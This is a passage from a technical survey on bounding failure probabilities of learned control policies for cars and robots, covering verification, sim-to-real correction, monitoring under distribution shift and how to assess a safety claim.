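"Without safety violation" in the title means that the failure probability stays below a chosen limit, here 10 percent, so some runs can still fail. Based on the true values in the paper, the average failure probability during learning was about 6.4 percent, so 10 million runs would include roughly 640,000 failures. Running the tested policy everywhere would have caused about 6 million failures. Mazumdar and colleagues leave large and continuous state spaces to future work. Their method also needs more knowledge than ordinary learning, because users must locate the dangers before they can draw a proxy set around them.

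### Turning an estimate into a bound

These estimates converge to the true probabilities if each state has a separate entry, every state is visited often enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. But convergence does not bound the error after any particular amount of training. Most real tasks also need a neural network to estimate p, and the network may give 0.1 percent for a state from which the car always crashes.

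Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show how to check such a network. Their network estimates a margin instead of a probability. The margin is how close the system will come to danger if it is controlled as safely as possible. They pick a threshold and treat every state with a higher estimated margin as safe. Then they draw N states from this region, run the policy from each, and count the failures, k. The Clopper–Pearson formula uses k and N to give an upper confidence bound on the unsafe fraction of the region, as it does for any region tested on fresh runs.

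The same check works for a learned failure probability, for example on the region of all starting states with an estimate below 0.5 percent.

Lin and Bansal tried their method on three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. In 3,684,118 runs started in one region, the cars failed 731 times, so, with 90 percent confidence, at least 99.979 percent of the region is safe. An earlier version accepted only regions with no sampled failures. Allowing some failures increased the certified region from 56 to 81 percent of the state space but lowered the guaranteed safe share of that region from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

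Choosing the threshold after seeing the failures normally makes the result too optimistic, but the effect is negligible here because Lin and Bansal set the error chance for these regions at 10⁻¹⁶. Even if they had tried a million thresholds on the same runs, the total error chance would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

Conformal prediction and the scenario theorem both give the same limit, and the standard form of conformal prediction is provably a special case of scenario optimisation. Engineers therefore cannot reduce the number of runs they need by switching from one theory to the other.

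A valid check may certify no region as safe if the learned estimate is poor. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any region at the required 99.99 percent level. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, penalising overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates, and could certify 19 percent of the state space. Training used the equations of motion, but the check can be run without them.

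### Carrying several proved models

Engineers often know part of the dynamics. They may know, for example, that a car's brakes deliver 4, 6 or 8 m/s², but not which. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with a formal proof that certain actions are safe if the model is correct. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it.

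A car travelling at 15 m/s with its brakes already acting needs 28.1 m to stop if it decelerates at 4 m/s², 18.75 m at 6 m/s² and 14.1 m at 8 m/s². While all three models of its braking remain possible, the car must leave a gap of at least 28.1 m. If it brakes hard on an empty road and slows at 6 m/s², it can discard the other two models and reduce the gap to 18.75 m.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system always stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate. If there is always a safe action that would expose each wrong model, and the learner keeps trying such actions, the probability that any wrong model remains falls towards zero. They also show how to create new models by changing the equations and the proof together, for instance to add a disturbance or make a stationary obstacle move.

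In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method by the same group had 204. The researchers also tested a car that had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk.

The guarantee fails if none of the initial models is accurate. If the published algorithm discards every model, it treats every action as safe, because it has no models left to check actions against. A real car would need a fallback for this case, such as slowing to a stop.

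Changing conditions cause a similar problem. A car that discards the 4 m/s² model on a dry road is unprotected when it reaches a wet one. In the cruise-control test, the unknown factor stayed constant within each episode. For the intersection and crosswalk, Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models at the start of each new task. A car would have to restore them whenever the road surface might have changed.

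### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data | Size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skovbekk and colleagues | Noisy transitions | Cells multiply with each variable | Known limits on the dynamics and noise |
| VELM | Transitions collected during training | Up to 7 variables | A compact formula, and an error band that holds everywhere |
| ReCORS | 1,000 calibration and 2,000 test runs | Up to 72 observed values | The policy observes the whole state |
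| Huh and Yang | 100 million steps for the simplest task | Up to a two-jointed arm | Exact estimates |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | 10 million runs | 12 states | A known proxy set and a safe policy for it |
| Lin and Bansal | 3.7 million test runs | Up to 9 variables | Test states drawn at random from the region |
| Fulton and Platzer | Observations during operation | Two road users at a time | One initial model is accurate |

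If engineers can describe the unsafe set but not the dynamics, a calibrated model like the one in ReCORS is the most practical of these choices for a machine with many sensors. If they have only a detector for failures, they can learn a danger estimate and check it on new runs.

Real hardware restricts the number of runs. At about 850 runs a day, the automated robot station could complete ReCORS's 3,000 runs within a week, but Lin and Bansal's test of the three cars would take it almost 12 years. An engineer checking a danger estimate on a real robot will therefore have to accept a much looser limit than Lin and Bansal's.

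## Whether the bound holds in use and what it can justify

If a car completes 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure probability is 0.3 percent per run at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to the simulator, policy version and mix of conditions used in those runs. But the car will later drive on real roads, probably with newer software, among people whose behaviour changes.

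*Total variation* measures how far apart two distributions of conditions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a list of separate conditions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Suppose 90 percent of test runs were on dry roads and 10 percent on wet ones, while the roads in use are 89 percent dry, 10 percent wet and 1 percent icy. The differences are 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, so the total variation is 1 percent.

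If the same conditions lead to failure equally often in the test and in use, the two failure probabilities cannot differ by more than the total variation:

failure probability in use ≤ 0.3% + 1% = 1.3%

A car that always crashes on ice could come close to this figure. The confidence is still 95 percent, but the mismatch accounts for most of the limit, so more testing barely lowers it. After 100,000 clean runs, the first term would fall to 0.003 percent and the total only to 1.003 percent. Real mismatches can be much larger than 1 percent. A worked example in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) has an estimated total variation of 0.129, which would raise a limit of 0.3 percent to 13.2 percent.

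A simulator that models the brakes slightly wrong violates the assumption that the same conditions have the same consequences in simulation and in reality, even if its mix of roads is perfect. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) therefore compare simulated and real outcomes instead of conditions. For pass-or-fail runs, they choose an allowance for how much the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one, and add it to the Clopper–Pearson limit. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting state varied. The limit held at the stated confidence whenever the resulting change in failure probability stayed within the allowance.

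Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be difficult. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, predict failures during operation and also assume a known limit on the mismatch. Real runs could confirm an allowance, but it would take many of them. If the simulated robot never fails, it takes 299 failure-free real runs to show that the real one fails at most 1 percent of the time, and those runs would establish that limit even without a simulator. As with importance sampling, the mix of conditions is easier to measure.

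### When the simulator differs from the world

A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world makes engineers overconfident, and one that is harder makes them look for faults that the real car does not have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the mismatch between simulation and reality. Most of them try to reduce it. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Even those measurements do not establish which differences would change a test result, so a more realistic camera image is weak evidence that the simulated car crashes when the real one would.

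A few real trials can correct many simulated ones if the engineers pair them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this SureSim. They draw many settings at random, simulate all of them, and run the real robot in a random few. The estimate is

average simulated result over all settings + average of (real − simulated) over the paired settings

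Suppose a robot fails in 10 percent of 10,000 simulated settings. Engineers also try 100 of these settings for real, and in those the simulated robot fails 14 times and the real one 17 times. The 100 settings were harder than usual, since the simulated robot failed in 14 percent of them but only 10 percent overall. The real failure rate was 3 percentage points above the simulated one, so the corrected estimate is 10 + 3 = 13 percent, compared with 17 percent from the real trials alone.

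Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained on 200 demonstrations with a tomato, handled the other objects. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

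Using 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval for the tomato policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25 percent more hardware effort, by the paper's measure of savings. The saving was over 20 percent for π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects.

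The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π₀. When the researchers left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. More simulation could not help, because the uncertainty came from the differences between the real and simulated scores in the 60 pairs.

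The guarantee also requires the paired and unpaired settings to come from the same distribution. In the experiment, the extra simulated objects came from a separate online library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. If the library's objects were easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate would be too high.

Pairing real trials with simulated ones helps much less when failures are rare. Suppose 60 real trials and their simulated counterparts all succeed. At 95 percent confidence, a danger missing from the simulator could still be present in up to 4.9 percent of real settings. Running more simulations would not lower this limit, which is the same as the 60 real trials would give without a simulator.

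### When the policy changes

Engineers can test a retrained policy on fresh runs, but on a real machine the first of those runs may be dangerous. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) calculates a bound before the new policy has made any runs. It starts from a tested base policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution. In every state, the new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as it is under the base policy.

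Retraining does not change the transition model, so it multiplies each step's contribution to the probability of a run by at most α. Over T steps, any run becomes at most αᵀ times as likely, and this includes every run that ends in failure. So if ε_base is the limit for the old policy, the limit for the new one is

ε_new = ε_base × αᵀ

The bound requires no transition model, but it grows very quickly with the length of the run. With ε_base = 0.9 percent and 21 steps, α = 1.1 gives a bound of 6.7 percent. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute, so α = 1.01 would multiply its bound by about 390. Keeping the bound from more than doubling over that minute would require that no action become more than about 0.12 percent more likely than before.

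The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues trained a cautious base policy and measured ε_base = 0.9 percent from about 10,000 runs. To keep T small, they made the robot decide a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run to 21 steps. They then retrained the policy for speed. At every step, a small optimisation program replaced the new policy's action distribution with the closest one that stayed within the limit set by α.

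The calculated limit reached 10 percent at α = 1.12 and 100 percent at about α = 1.25. Over the same range, a limit based on 1,000 test runs stayed around 2.5 percent. At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only slightly faster, in an average of 13.7 steps instead of 14.0. At α = 100, a policy trained under the restriction needed only 12.0 steps, and the limit from test runs was still about 2.5 percent. A policy trained without regard for the hazard became much more dangerous at that setting.

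SPoRt can therefore justify a cautious first trial of a slightly changed policy. Fresh runs then give a much better limit. SPoRt cannot handle a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, because any change of action would make the ratio infinite.

*SafeAdapt* restricts the network's parameters instead of its action probabilities. The engineer supplies a function that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe. The method lists every state that has an unsafe action. It then computes a box around the current parameters within which the network always prefers a safe action in those states. After each update during ordinary retraining, the program moves any parameter outside the box back to its edge.

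To prove that every network in the box prefers a safe action, the program bounds the total probability of the safe actions. With three safe actions, a total above 75 percent is enough, because at least one safe action then has more than 25 percent and any unsafe action has less.

The researchers trained a policy to cross a small grid with holes in the ice, then retrained it on a grid with the holes elsewhere. Averaged over ten repetitions, ordinary retraining left the policy safe on the original grid in 10 percent of runs. A standard method for reducing forgetting raised this to 60 percent, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100 percent. The policies retrained with each of the three methods reached the goal on the new grid every time.

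The guarantee covers only the original grid. A warehouse robot retrained for a second building would still be certified only for the first. The method also needs a finite list of states, and its safety labels require partial knowledge of the transition model, because they depend on which actions could lead directly into danger.

### When conditions or other road users change

A change in the mix of known conditions is the easiest kind to correct for, because engineers only need a new count of the trips in each condition. Suppose a car's upper limits are 0.1 percent on dry roads and 2 percent on wet ones, and both limits hold jointly with 95 percent confidence. If 10 percent of its trips are wet, the overall limit is 0.29 percent. In a winter when 40 percent are wet, it is 0.86 percent.

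Changes in the outcomes of familiar-looking situations are harder to notice. These may occur because other drivers begin to treat the car differently or because its brakes wear. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of certificates for machine-learning systems in general, found that monitoring was slow to detect such changes. Within 2,000 checks, it detected only 11.3 percent of shifts with a severity of 2.5 percent.

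The most direct form of monitoring is to count failures. The betting rule that N-SCORE uses to compare two policies can also do this, raising an alarm when the evidence against the old limit reaches 20. If the limit is 0.3 percent and the monitor is meant to detect a rise to 1 percent, each failure multiplies the evidence by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and each safe run multiplies it by 99/99.7, or about 0.993. As long as the true failure probability stays at or below 0.3 percent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. If it rises to 1 percent, the alarm typically comes after about 600 runs, including six failures.

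Six failures may be acceptable for a robot that drops parcels, but not for a car that hits people. Engineers can instead monitor more common warning signs, such as hard braking or very small gaps, if they measured how often these occurred in the original test.

Engineers who verified the policy with a transition model can also check every step against that model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line of cells. According to the model, a command to move right succeeds between 65 and 85 percent of the time. The monitor multiplies its evidence by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each slip. If the model is correct, these updates cannot raise the evidence on average. If a wind raises the true success rate to 95 percent, the evidence will typically reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about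 67 moves to the right, even without an accident. The alarm shows only that the model is wrong, and the robot may even have become safer.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of cases people must label. An automatic labeller judges many cases, people judge a few, and the differences between their labels are used to correct the automatic ones, much as real trials correct the simulator in SureSim. The system raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average risk since release exceeds an upper limit on the risk measured in testing, plus a tolerance. The experiments covered image recognition, language models and telecommunications, so the method still needs to be tested on vehicles.

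A failure rate averaged since release responds slowly to a recent change. If a robot fails in 0.1 percent of runs for 100 days and then in 1 percent, its average failure rate takes another 29 days to pass 0.3 percent, even with perfect measurement. A second monitor that looks only at recent weeks would react sooner, though the two would have to share the permitted chance of a false alarm.

The team should decide before release what will make it withdraw the claim. Withdrawal should be automatic for a new policy version, a new sensor, or conditions that the test never included, such as the first snow. An alarm should at least restrict the machine to places and speeds where the evidence still applies. One crash does not contradict a limit of 0.3 percent, which allows about three failures in 1,000 runs, but a crash of a kind that never occurred in testing is a reason to look for a change in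 conditions. The absence of an alarm does not predict future safety. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) points out that stronger assurances about the future need extra assumptions, such as how fast conditions can change.

### From a limit to a decision

The harm from a given failure probability depends on how often the machine runs. With an upper limit of 0.3 percent per merge, a fleet that makes 10,000 merges a day could average up to 30 collisions a day. The people responsible for the release therefore need to set an acceptable failure probability first, based on the number of runs and the severity of a failure. The policy passes if the test's upper limit is below that threshold, and fails if the lower limit is above it; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

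Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, place such tests within a longer process called AMLAS-RL, which produces a written safety argument in six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the reinforcement learning engineers can use.
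3. Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Train the policy and test it internally.
5. Have a separate team verify it, using a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the policy in the full system, test it there and record its errors.

If the policy fails at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one. The separation in stage 5 matters because developers who know the final test can tune the policy to pass it.

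The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to estimate a simplified transition model, called a Markov model, and analysed it with a probabilistic model checker.

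| | Requirement | Internal test | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements from random starts but not from starts near the obstacle, so they send it back to stage 3. The targeted trials were worth running because they revealed a weakness that the random trials had not.

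But Imrie and colleagues compare the observed averages with the thresholds without allowing for chance. With 304 successes in 500 random trials, the lower limit on the success probability is only about 57 percent at 95 percent confidence. The vehicle would have needed about 319 successes to show a success probability of at least 60 percent. Its failure to reach 60 percent near the obstacle is equally uncertain, since a vehicle that truly succeeds 60 percent of the time would do that badly in about a quarter of such tests. The collision result from random starts is sounder, because the upper limit on the collision probability is about 7.4 percent, below the required 10 percent. Near the obstacle that limit is about 11 percent, so those trials do not establish that the vehicle meets the requirement.

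The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average across missions cannot show that every mission meets it. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 steps, but half the missions would violate the requirement.

The Markov model's states record the vehicle's energy, its distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it has arrived or crashed. They omit its direction, so a vehicle driving toward the obstacle can be in the same state as one driving away from it. The printed formulas also swap the codes for arriving and crashing, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 percent of missions. Counting the collisions in the 5,000 trials used to build the model could have given a limit on collisions directly.

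### Assessing a claim: "1,000 simulated merges without a collision"

If a company offers this sentence as evidence that its policy can merge safely onto a motorway, an assessor should ask six questions. Each answer can change the limit or what it applies to.

| Question | How the answer affects the claim |
|---|---|
| Which policy version made the runs? | If the company has retrained the policy since, the limit applies only to the old version. |
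| Which conditions did the runs cover, and how did the team choose them? | Fifty traffic scenes repeated 20 times each, with almost no variation, count as 50 runs. The limit is then 5.8%. |
| Who or what labelled the failures? | If the collision detector misses 20% of collisions, a limit of 0.30% becomes 0.375%. Forcing another driver off the road may not count at all. |
| How many runs were there, and who fixed the number? | If the team fixed 1,000 in advance, the usual formula applies. If it kept restarting until it had 1,000 clean runs, the formula gives no valid limit. |
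| What are ε and δ? | The sentence gives neither. With 1,000 independent runs, ε is 0.30% for δ = 5% and 0.46% for δ = 1%. |
| What did the team try and leave out? | If this was the best of 20 versions, all tested this way, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.60%. |

The assessor should ask for records as well as answers, including records of failed runs, discarded versions and runs that the simulator did not finish. Unfinished runs matter because a merge cut off by a software error might otherwise have ended in a collision.

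If all six questions have good answers, the claim supports saying, with 95 percent confidence, that this version collides in at most 0.30 percent of merges in this simulator with this mix of traffic. If the company chose the best of 20 versions and used the detector that misses a fifth of collisions, the bound rises to 0.75 percent. Allowing 1 percentage point for the difference between the simulator and the road raises it to 1.75 percent, although the company would still need evidence that 1 point is enough.

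For a car that merges ten times a day, a bound of 0.30 percent would allow a collision about once a month, and a bound of 1.75 percent about once every six days. The true rates may be far lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show it. The result justifies trials on a closed track with soft targets, where the engineers could pair real merges with simulated ones, but it is much too weak to justify removing the safety driver on a public motorway.
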